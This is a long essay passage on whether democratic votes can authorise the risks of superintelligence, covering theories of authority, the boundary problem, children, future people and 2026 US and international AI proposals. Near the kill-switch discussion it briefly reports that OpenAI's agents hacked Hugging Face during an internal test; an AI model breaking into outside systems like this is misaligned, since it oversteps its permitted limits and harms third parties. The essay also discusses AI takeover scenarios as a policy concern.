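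In 2006 the legal scholar Dan Kahan, with Slovic and two others, argued that people's views of danger partly express their ideas of a good society. Someone who distrusts large companies may see more danger in a chemical plant than someone who admires them, and an official who dismissed that fear as an error might be dismissing a political view. Kahan and his colleagues therefore wanted procedures that are "genuinely deliberative, open, and democratic" (quoted in *The 'Better Argument' in Legitimate Risk Governance*). That chapter argues that careful public discussion can correct some distorted perceptions, so a government need not choose between raw public opinion and rule by experts.

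Kahan's point does not make every fear reasonable. A person's politics cannot change how many people a chemical leak would kill, and Sunstein is right that a regulator should get such facts from people who know them. The case is strong for letting engineers estimate a valve's failure rate, because they can test the valve thousands of times.

Experts know less about advanced AI, and they disagree as widely as Hubinger and Yann LeCun do about extinction. They still know far more than other people about what present models can do, and any limit on risk should take that knowledge into account. But it gives them no special insight into how much danger is worth accepting. A voter who cannot tell a risk of one in 100,000 from one in 10 million may still have a sound opinion on whether to accept a one in 50 chance of her children dying to find out what came before the Big Bang.

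## What a democratic decision can authorise

If the public decides how much AI risk is acceptable, some people will be outvoted. Suppose a country holds a referendum on whether a company may launch a superintelligence that has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and 60% of voters say yes. Someone who voted no has not consented, so they have a duty not to obstruct the launch only if the majority has authority over them. Political philosophers explain this authority in several ways, mostly with taxes, schools and wars in mind.

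### Why a vote might bind the people who lose it

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano) bases democratic authority on equality. *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from the fact that people who live together need common rules but disagree about what they should be. Each person tends to favour rules that suit her own interests and experience. Nobody can settle the disagreement by insisting that she is right, because the others are just as sure of their own views. An equal vote treats everyone as an equal in a way they can all see. Someone who ignores the result because she lost puts her own judgement above everybody else's, which wrongs them even if her judgement was better.

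This gives the referendum real weight. A company that launched without asking anyone would be putting its judgement above everybody else's, and the vote avoids that. The majority would not be singling anyone out either, since extinction would kill them along with the people they outvoted. But Christiano thinks a majority loses its authority when it denies people the equality its authority rests on, for example by taking away their votes or basic liberties. Extinction would take these away from everyone. His principle does not settle whether a 10% chance of extinction goes too far, because he was mainly concerned with laws that are certain to take rights away.

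David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), objects that equality alone cannot explain why democratic decisions have authority. A coin toss also gives everyone an equal chance of getting their way, but nobody thinks a coin should decide whether a country goes to war. Estlund thinks a good procedure must also tend to reach good decisions, but he denies that this justifies rule by experts. People can always answer an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", because in his view knowing best does not give anyone a right to rule.

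In Estlund's view, a procedure has authority only if its justification is acceptable to all qualified (roughly, all reasonable) points of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, so rule by experts fails this test. Democracy passes if it is better than chance at making correct decisions and no other acceptable procedure does better. Even its mistaken decisions can then bind people, just as a jailer should usually hold a prisoner whom a fair jury has wrongly convicted.

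A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows how much can depend on voters' judgement. Suppose 10,001 people vote independently on a question that has a right answer. The majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter has a 51% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 49% chance. The theorem illustrates why Estlund's condition is hard to meet for superintelligence, though he does not rest his case on it. Voters can learn from a failed economic policy and remove the government that chose it. But no electorate has ever seen the results of approving a superintelligence, so a person could reasonably doubt that voters would do better than chance.

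Joseph Raz, whose idea of autonomy John Oberdiek uses, starts from people's reasons for acting rather than from voting. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one person has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons she already has by following the first's instructions than by relying on her own judgement. For example, a hiker who wants to avoid avalanches does well to obey a warden who closes a path. Governments can have this kind of authority because they know more than most citizens or can get people to act together.

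Raz's account fits an order to stop better than permission to launch. AI companies already have good reasons not to cause a catastrophe, but each fears falling behind if it slows down alone. The American senator Adam Schiff calls this a collective action problem for the whole industry, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A government that gave every company the same order would help them all act on reasons they already have.

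A launch is different, because on Raz's account the decision has authority over the woman who voted no only if she would serve her own reasons better by accepting it than by resisting it. That might be true of a dying man, but not of a healthy 20-year-old who would be safer if the company waited a year. Raz accepts that a government can have more authority over some people than over others. A researcher who knows more than any legislator about a model's dangers would have no duty to defer to legislators on that question. Raz's account also doesn't require a vote, since a competent agency could have more authority than a badly informed parliament.

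### The rights of the people who voted no

An opponent of the referendum could put the case against it like this:

1. A majority may not dispose of a minority's basic rights.
2. The right not to be killed is a basic right.
3. Launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone disposes of that right.
4. So a majority may not authorise the launch.

Most supporters of democracy accept the first premise. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley gives the example that Christians may not force other people to go to church. He criticises "homogenising democracy", the idea that the majority secretly agrees about what is good and may organise all of society around it. The second premise is hard to deny.

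The third is the weak one, because exposing someone to a risk of death is not the same as killing them. If it were, no parliament could allow traffic fast enough to kill people. Democracies have also imposed much larger risks than traffic. About 16 million Americans served in the armed forces during the Second World War, most of them conscripts, and about 405,000 of them (2.5%) died. That exceeds the 2% risk of catastrophe that Scott Aaronson said he might accept for everyone. Some of those conscripts had surely opposed the war, but few people would say that Congress lacked the authority to draft them.

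But conscription is a poor model for an AI launch. Congress imposed those risks to defend the country against an attack, and it let conscientious objectors do other work. A soldier who died also left behind a society that could mourn him, support his family and argue about whether the war had been worth it. A government that accepted a similar risk of human extinction in return for better medicines would have a weaker reason and could offer nobody an alternative.

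The argument therefore works against large risks that a country has no urgent need to run, but not against very small ones. A vote matters most for the risks in between, where reasonable people disagree about whether the benefits are worth the danger. In those cases, the losing side is entitled to be heard and counted equally, but not obviously entitled to get its way.

### Decisions that nobody can reverse

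People who lose a vote can usually try again, which is one reason they can accept defeat. A party that loses an argument about taxes, for example, can campaign to change them at the next election. If a superintelligence killed everyone or took permanent control of the world, the losing side would have no later election in which to persuade the others that they had been wrong.

Democracies make some irreversible decisions. A parliament that floods a valley for a reservoir destroys the villages in it for good, and one that goes to war cannot bring back the dead. But the villagers can still vote out the government, demand compensation and stop it from flooding the next valley. A decision that also destroys the means of correcting later mistakes needs a stronger justification.

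Refusing to launch can be irreversible too. The man with five years left may not live to vote again. Refusal could also be irreversible for humanity as a whole. In his presentation *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, the philosopher Seth Lazar says the range of possible outcomes is very wide. He thinks people may no longer be able to use networked computers by the end of the 2030s, but that AI may also be the best hope of escaping a set of crises that reinforce one another. If AI is the best hope of escaping them, waiting too long could do permanent damage.

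Still, a ban usually leaves more choices open than a launch, which could cause an extinction that no later vote could reverse. Congress can repeal any law it passes, so a later majority could end even a "permanent" ban on superintelligence. The dying man has a strong complaint against such a ban, but the people who survive him can lift it.

One way to protect the losing side is to require more than a simple majority for decisions that are hard to undo. Many countries already do this for constitutional changes. A two-thirds rule would have stopped the launch in the imagined referendum, and Häggström similarly wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Such a rule would leave fewer people exposed against their will, but even if 90% of eight billion people approved, 800 million would not have approved.

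A supermajority rule also helps whichever side benefits from inaction. If companies may build superintelligence until a law forbids it, making laws hard to pass favours the builders. The United States already works this way. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after that month's midterm elections, Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Under the Senate's rules, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. If President Donald Trump vetoed a ban, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if all Democrats voted to override, they would need 11 more senators and about 30 more representatives, and 34 senators could block the ban for everyone.

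Someone who wants broad agreement before an irreversible decision has to change what happens if no agreement is reached, as well as the number of votes required. For example, a law could forbid superintelligence until two-thirds of the legislature approved it. But that law would itself need enough votes to pass under the present rules.

### Whether to build it at all

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the public has not yet had to vote on launching one. In early 2024, Lazar and Pascal asked in *AGI and Democracy* whether democracies should allow companies to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the first place. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Lazar and Pascal noted that companies were working hard to create it and expected to succeed within two to five years. They warned that if the public did not help shape that aim soon,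 it might lose the chance.

Their question exposes a gap in what some of the companies are now asking for. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions and wants democratic governments to have more say. In September 2026 he urged the industry to develop AI more slowly. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that many AI leaders said governments could play a crucial role in supervising development. But supervising a project is different from deciding whether it should exist, and people who are consulted only after it is under way may fairly complain that nobody asked them whether it should start.

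Amodei could reply that nothing irreversible has happened yet, and this is largely right. Training a more capable model is a new decision each time, and a legislature could still forbid the next one. But earlier decisions make it harder to do so. Companies have raised money, built data centres and hired staff assuming they will be allowed to continue, and a government that stopped them would face objections it would not have faced in 2020.

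Companies sometimes say their products democratise AI, meaning that anyone can use them. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues argue in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* that this leaves out collective governance. They give the example of a toy laboratory containing real uranium, which American parents could buy for their children in the 1950s. Being able to buy uranium gave these families no say in nuclear policy.

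Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes proposals to involve more people more directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that AI does not generally raise the questions of legitimacy that public participation is meant to answer, and that participation duplicates the work of existing institutions. In his view, participation also uses up resources and so creates new injustices, overlooks some moral problems, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that worry its supporters. He would rather democratise the agencies and executives that already make public decisions.

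These objections are strong against asking the public to vote on the design of every chatbot. They are weaker when the decision is whether to expose everyone to a risk of extinction, because anyone who makes that decision for billions of people clearly needs the right to make it. Himmelreich's preference for existing institutions is also compatible with a law against superintelligence, since parliaments and agencies already exist. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* objects that people who propose such outside control underestimate how far AI already influences democratic processes. An elected body is a less independent judge of an industry when that industry's products shape what voters read or its money pays for campaigns.

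Porter and Gibbons (2024), in *Existential risk and equal political liberty*, challenge democracy more fundamentally by arguing that justice does not require it. John Rawls thought that the people who choose principles of justice in his theory would insist on equal political liberty, and therefore on democracy. Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would also care greatly about avoiding human extinction, and that democracy may not always minimise that risk. Nobody knows which political system would. They prefer "political experimentalism", which would allow some undemocratic systems that might reduce existential risk.

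Voters may well neglect a danger that nobody has experienced, which seriously challenges the view that a vote is always enough. But a society can learn from a failed political experiment only if it survives the failure, and an undemocratic government that took too much risk would be harder to remove. The argument also gives AI companies little support. It could support a cautious council of unelected officials, but nobody has put the companies in charge because they are good at preventing extinction, and some of their own staff think they are making it more likely.

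Defenders of free innovation reject the demand for permission altogether, a view the policy analyst Adam Thierer calls permissionless innovation. In his 2014 book of that name, he argued that people should be free to try out a new technology unless those who want to restrict it can make a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. Inventors did not need a vote to build the printing press or the web, and a frightened majority might have stopped them if they had.

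Thierer's approach suits inventions like early air bags better than it suits a technology whose first serious fault might kill everyone. His exception for serious harm also leaves open who decides whether the case for applying it is compelling. The exception offers little protection if the developer decides. If a public body decides, the developer needs its permission in the cases that matter most.

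### Silence, approval and prohibition

A legislature can leave a dangerous activity unregulated, make it depend on an agency's approval, or forbid it. As of early December 2026, the United States is closest to the first. No federal law governs whether a company may build a superintelligence or how much danger it may create in doing so. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. He called it "morally binding", but AP notes that it is voluntary and relies mainly on measures such as safety audits.

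Some law does apply, however. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says that the Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, and calls this awkward. States have also passed their own laws. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November experts advising California's governor recommended that the state set safety standards itself and gain the power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

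Several bills would replace this mixture with clearer rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The government would license independent organisations to assess these developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

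The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this version left companies to decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. The two descriptions are compatible, because a company would not need approval to release a model, but the government could step in if it saw a catastrophe coming. This protects people only if officials notice the danger in time and can show that it is imminent, which is difficult for a kind of harm that has never happened.

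Trahan has since revised the bill to keep stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. Independent organisations would test the models.

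The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. The commerce secretary could block a model, and a federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. In practice, this could stop a company from fully automating its AI research. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary would receive emergency powers almost immediately.

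Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Their summary defines it as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that is capable enough to dominate people, for example by overthrowing the American government. Courts would have to decide how broadly to read the first part, such as whether it covers a model that proves theorems better than any mathematician but cannot run a restaurant.

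| Proposal | What it would control | Who would decide | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Release, and development in an emergency | The developer, unless the Commerce Department steps in | In House committees since July; Trahan has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act | Release | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use, release and the pace of development | CAISI and the commerce secretary | Discussion draft |
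| Sanders–Casar bill | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Congress | Announced on 3 September; still a proposal |

None of these proposals is law. Any bill that Congress does not pass before new members take office in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

If Congress passed the MONITOR Act and the regulator approved a model, the developer could cite the approval of officials authorised by an elected legislature. This would answer part of the complaint about domination, because the company could no longer act as it pleased. But unless Congress also said how much risk was too much, it would leave the hardest judgement to the agency. The commerce secretary could then call one model "unacceptably dangerous" and approve another with twice the chance of catastrophe without breaking any numerical rule.

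Depending on its details, an approval scheme can still let companies release models without an official judgment on their safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release. But CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff, it might miss many deadlines, and companies would release models that no official had judged safe.

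The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to other people, and only incidents outside structured tests. The breach began in one of OpenAI's own tests, with a model it had not released.

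A ban would make it clearer who decides, because elected members would settle the question themselves. The dying man could still object, but he would know whom to vote against. A ban would also restrict companies without exposing anyone to a new danger of the same kind.

### Does the absence of a law count as permission?

In most legal systems, people may do whatever the law does not forbid. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that the liberties of subjects depend on the silence of the law. An AI company can therefore say that it is acting legally, and that elected politicians could have stopped it if they had wanted to.

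But a legal liberty only means that the state will not punish the company. The people exposed to the risk may still have a complaint. Suppose a man fills his cellar with dynamite in a town that has no rule about explosives because nobody had thought of storing them at home. His neighbours have not accepted the danger. If the council had discussed the matter, heard their objections and voted to allow it, he could at least say they had been able to take part in the decision.

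A legislature may fail to act on a danger because it has not noticed it, because it has considered it and decided to allow it, or because its members cannot agree. Congress can no longer claim to be unaware of the dangers of AI. In September 2026 the House had one week to act before breaking for the election campaign, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed. A crowded calendar and a wish for more time explain why no law passed, but neither these reasons nor a failure to agree shows that Congress judged the risk worth taking.

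Elections centred on AI risk, which Häggström wanted, might fill part of the gap. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters in the 2026 midterms said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This gives the new Congress a good reason to act, but it doesn't show what voters want Congress to do. Someone who voted against a data centre may have been concerned about electricity prices, and no candidate's victory settled whether anyone may build a superintelligence.

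A company's best claim to democratic permission, at least within the United States, is that Americans elected Trump in 2024 and he prefers self-policing to regulation. But a patient's consent covers an act only as the patient understands it, and democratic permission has the same limit. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". If he permits the technology because he thinks it cannot cause a catastrophe, he has not accepted a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe on anyone's behalf.

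## Whose agreement counts: other countries, children and future people

Even if Congress knowingly accepted a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, it would be acting for a country with about 4% of the world's population. The launch would endanger everyone else just as much, but they can't vote in American elections. Political philosophers call the question of who should take part in a decision the "boundary problem".

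A vote alone cannot settle who should get to vote. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of the 1998 Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved it in referendums, while the British government acted for voters in Great Britain. Some unionists would have preferred to ask the whole United Kingdom, but a nationalist could have called that electorate rigged. An earlier referendum on who should vote would not have helped, because somebody would first have had to decide who could vote in that one. The political theorist Frederick Whelan described this regress in 1983 and concluded that democratic theory cannot determine where the boundaries should lie.

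Arrhenius replies that philosophers can work out by argument who ought to vote, just as they work out what else democracy requires. This stops the regress in theory, but in practice some institution still has to draw up the list of voters.

Counting only the agreement of people who live inside a country's borders is simple, but it can exclude those most at risk. Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant just across the water from Denmark, with all of Copenhagen within 40 kilometres. Swedes controlled the choice of site through their parliament, and Danes had hardly any influence on it, although a serious accident might have hurt them most.

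### Everyone affected

Cases like Barsebäck make the all-affected principle attractive, on which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to a basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

Who is affected by a vote can seem to depend on its outcome. Suppose a town is choosing between a park and a chemical plant that would pollute a village downstream. Only the plant would harm the villagers, so it seems that nobody can tell whether they should vote until the votes are counted.

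Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), answered that a say should go to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. The villagers could then vote even before anyone proposes the plant, because someone might. But nearly every decision could affect nearly anyone, so the principle, taken strictly, leads to one worldwide electorate that votes on everything.

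Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, adds that including too many voters does no harm, because people with no interest in the result will vote at random. But random votes can still change the result. If 1,000 villagers split 510 to 490 and a million strangers vote at random, the strangers will usually favour one side by hundreds of votes, so the side that most villagers support will win only about 51% of the time.

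*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but objects that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries. Arrhenius defends a narrower reading. On his reading, the villagers have a stake if they would be better off under some of the options actually under discussion than under others, whichever option wins. Their influence can also depend on the size and probability of the effects.

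Both readings give everyone a say in a launch that might kill everyone, but on the narrower one, the size of each person's say depends on how dangerous the launch is. A Kenyan farmer has his life at stake if Evan Hubinger is right about the risk of extinction, but much less at stake, and perhaps little claim to be heard, if Yann LeCun is right. A developer that persuaded the world that its model was safe would therefore also persuade it that fewer people needed to be asked.

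### Everyone bound by the law

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who must obey the resulting laws. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini treats these two principles as the leading answers to the boundary problem, ahead of a third that gives the decision to people who share national, social or cultural ties. Others defend existing states. Song, for example, argues in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that both newer principles pay too little attention to the conditions democracy needs to work.

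The all-subjected principle seems closer to how elections work now, but Arrhenius doubts that it is much narrower. A tourist who spends two weeks a year in South Africa has to obey its laws while there. In one sense the laws bind everyone, since anyone who went there and broke them could face prosecution. A stricter version counts only people who both have duties under a country's laws and are subject to the institutions that enforce them.

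On the stricter version of the principle, a Kenyan has no say when Congress approves the launch of an AI model, because the approval does not order her to do anything. But then the approval also gives her no duty to put up with the danger. An American who opposed the launch might have to accept the result because Congress has authority over him, but it has no such authority over her. The principle therefore explains why she cannot vote in American elections, but it does not give the developer permission to endanger her.

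*Defining the demos* argues that theorists should worry less about who makes a decision and more about what a group may do to outsiders. A person may run her own life but may not injure her neighbours, and a country might be limited in a similar way. Sweden could then build a power station without giving Danes a vote, as long as it kept Denmark safe.

This works fairly well for a power station, which a government can move away from the border. But Congress could not confine the danger of a superintelligence to the United States. It would have to keep the risk small enough to impose on foreigners without asking them, or find a way to ask them.

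### The rejected suitors

Robert Nozick thought the all-affected principle was plainly wrong. In his example, four men propose to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

Arrhenius answers that people can have a say without having a vote, and that some can have more say than others. The woman's interest in choosing her own husband is so basic that she should have a veto. The suitors have only the right to try to persuade her, for example with flowers and poems, which she may ignore.

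Nozick's example does not carry over well to a risk of death, because the three rejected men lose something they hoped for but had no claim to, whereas a person who dies in an AI catastrophe loses a life that was already hers. The bride can choose a husband without consulting her neighbours, but they would be entitled to object if she also planned a firework display that could burn down their houses. An AI developer's launch is more like the firework display.

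Nozick's other example is Thidwick, a moose in a children's book who lets smaller animals live in his antlers. Nozick doubts that the animals should be able to vote on whether Thidwick crosses a lake to find more food. Arrhenius thinks they should have a vote if they can reason and the crossing is a matter of life and death for them, while Thidwick would gain only greener grass. They might deserve a veto. If so, everyone exposed to a serious risk of extinction might deserve a veto too, which raises the dilemma about consent again.

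The suitors are more like people who would lose from a ban on superintelligence. A Brazilian patient who hopes that superintelligence will cure him has far more at stake than any suitor, but he has no obvious claim on an American company to build it. Congress would still owe him a good reason if it forbade the company to try.

### Deciding for a citizen of Kenya or Brazil

When deciding how much AI risk to allow, Congress could give a Kenyan's life the same weight as an American's. This would probably lead to a better decision, but it would not give Congress the right to make that decision without asking Kenyans.

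The Kenyan's own government has a better claim to agree to the risk on her behalf, because she can help vote it out. If Kenya and Brazil joined a treaty that set a limit on AI risk, and Congress approved a launch within that limit, Kenyans and Brazilians would have had an indirect say. Without such an agreement, an American vote could at most make the launch legitimate for Americans.

No government has agreed to anything like this, although several international efforts began in 2026. In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. He described AI as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" and said that most nations had had no say in it, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. All 193 UN members could take part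 in the dialogue, but it is a discussion forum and binds nobody.

In September, 22 political leaders, including Kenya's, signed a statement proposed by Finland and Norway. They asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI systems reached certain levels of ability. The statement is not binding, and neither the United States nor China signed it (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

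The United States and China have instead talked to each other. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding also does not limit what companies may build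 for civilian use.

The Paris Call for AI safety and security, launched on 9 November, goes into more detail. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the call's first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

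ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to publish the known risks of their models, let qualified outsiders evaluate them and set up ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Clear responsibility might help a Kenyan hospital recover its losses after a cyberattack, but it would be no use after human extinction. The promises are voluntary, and the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

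Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called for a worldwide framework for managing AI risks. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he wants it in place by next year, with independent oversight. His call is so far only an invitation to begin talks, and he leaves office at the end of December.

French President Emmanuel Macron told the same summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the Paris Call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wants companies to accept the call's principles before they can sell in a country's market. That would give large markets some power over developers. But Kenya could bar a model from its market and still be exposed to risks from the model's launch in California.

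### A veto for every government

None of these efforts lets Kenya refuse a launch. A treaty could give every government a veto, but then any one of the 193, including dictatorships, could block a technology that the rest of the world wanted. A government could also withhold approval until a company supplied it with cheap chips or trained a model not to discuss the country's political prisoners.

Existing international bodies show how hard it is to share this power fairly. If the UN Security Council had to approve each launch, Russia and China could use their vetoes as permanent members to block one, while Kenya and Brazil would have no veto. Requiring a simple majority of all UN members would give no country a veto, but the 97 smallest members, enough for a majority, have less than 5% of the world's people. If votes depended on population instead, India and China would together have more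 than a third of the votes.

The objection about dictatorships is partly right, because an unelected ruler cannot give his people's agreement by signing a treaty. But his people are as exposed to the risk as anyone else, and leaving their country out would not give them a say. The objection also applies to the present arrangement, because one of the two countries with the leading developers is not a democracy, and a launch there could expose Americans to a risk that no elected government had approved.

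The more serious problem is that governments could use a veto to steer AI companies. They could trade a veto over everything a company does for other things they want, so they would have reason to abuse it. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways to verify what AI systems can do.

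A narrow treaty could similarly let governments object to the risk of catastrophe but not to a model's output about them. Governments might still pretend to worry about safety to gain bargaining power. This would be harder if blocking a launch required a group of countries with a substantial share of the world's population. No single government could then hold out for a reward, though a small country that was sincerely afraid could not stop the launch by itself.

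### Children

About 2.4 billion people are under 18, and hardly any of them can vote. Goodin notes that democracies implicitly rely on parents to vote with their children's interests in mind. Some reformers would give parents extra votes to cast for their children. This could change the result of a referendum on superintelligence. Suppose 100 adults vote 60 to 40 for a launch, but the 60 supporters have 20 children in total and the 40 opponents have 50. If all the parents cast their children's votes the same way as their own, the launch loses 90 to 80.

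Parents may not vote in their children's interests, since a sick parent may need an earlier launch than a healthy child. Grandparents have the most to gain from an early launch, so Goodin's suspicion that they would be more impartial guardians than parents may hold on other subjects but not on this one.

Parents may agree to a dangerous operation for a sick child because the child needs it, but they have much less freedom to enter a healthy child in a dangerous experiment. Launching an AI system combines these cases, since it might save a dying child and would also endanger a healthy one. The dying child's parents can consent for her, but not for other people's children.

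Governments have paid most attention to children who use AI. In July, Guterres proposed a pledge that no company should offer children an AI system without testing it for their safety and allowing independent oversight. In November, dozens of countries signed the Children First Declaration in France. Macron said the signatories had agreed that no AI system should reach children without being tested and authorised, according to UA.News' *UAE and dozens sign AI safety declaration for children*.

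These rules could protect a girl from a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but not from a catastrophe caused by a model she had never used. The signatories of the November declaration also aim for concrete results by 2045, the year a child born in 2026 turns 19.

### People who do not exist yet

Children can grow up and complain about what adults did. It is less clear whether people who have not been born could have the same complaint, because today's choices affect who will be born. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so even a small change in when a couple conceive would give them a different child. Launching a superintelligence, or delaying it, would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed if the other choice had been made.

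Suppose a developer launches too early, and AI systems take permanent control of the world without killing everyone. In 2200 a woman called Lena is born into a life that is worth living but has little freedom. She wants to complain that the developer should have waited. But if it had, she would never have been born, so the early launch has not made her worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

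The early launch may have been bad because other, freer people could have lived instead of Lena's generation, but that does not give Lena a complaint of her own. The contractualist Rahul Kumar suggests that we can owe duties to whoever ends up in a certain position. A landlord who rents out a flat with dangerous wiring wrongs the tenant, whoever she turns out to be. She can complain even if she could not have afforded a safe flat and would otherwise have been homeless.

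Goodin's work supports a similar answer. He argues that one generation of voters may not bind the next, because each has an equal claim to make its own laws. Permanent AI control would take this power away from the people alive in 2200, whoever they are.

These answers explain how a launch could wrong people who live after it, but extinction would leave nobody like Lena. If extinction wronged people who are never born, contraception presumably would too, and hardly anyone thinks a couple who decide against a third child have wronged that child. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) that, on Scanlon's theory, causing extinction can wrong people by killing them early or making them suffer, but not by preventing others from existing.

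This seems right about who can complain, but extinction could still be worse than eight billion separate deaths. Someone can believe that the end of all later generations would be a terrible loss, and that it is wrong to risk it, without thinking that it wrongs people who would never exist. Living people also have a complaint if they want humanity to continue after them.

### Speaking for the future

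People who will exist in the future still have interests, and Goodin thinks that democracy requires some protection for them. They cannot vote, but courts already appoint guardians for people who cannot manage their own affairs. He doubts that personal guardians would work over long periods. He calculates that if everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a person will have 256 descendants in the tenth generation. The correct figure is 1,024, because the number doubles ten times, and this strengthens his point. Nobody can care about 1,024 strangers as a parent would, and each of those strangers has 1,023 other equally close ancestors.

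Goodin would consider appointing a Commissioner for the Future instead. A law would set out the state's duties to later generations, and the commissioner could object when the state broke them. Voters could still overrule the commissioner or abolish the office, but Goodin thinks doing so would be undemocratic.

*Defining the demos* argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only those who can act should have a vote. This counts against giving such a commissioner votes. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* distinguishes giving everyone affected an equal chance to take part from giving them influence in proportion to their stakes. Counting everyone equally would also create a practical difficulty. If 10¹⁶ people might live on Earth in future, they would outnumber people alive today by more than a million to one, and their representative would win every vote. A power to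 delay a launch or demand an explanation would avoid this, but it would protect future people less.

Any commissioner would also have to guess what future people will want. Cremer and Kemp warn that many people may not share the view that possible future lives matter as much as existing ones, and they call for more research into public opinion. Commissioners with different values could give opposite advice about the same launch, and the future people they represented could not remove them from office. A commissioner who believed that humanity must reach technological maturity might want to speed up the launch, while one who wanted to leave Lena's generation free to choose might want to delay it.

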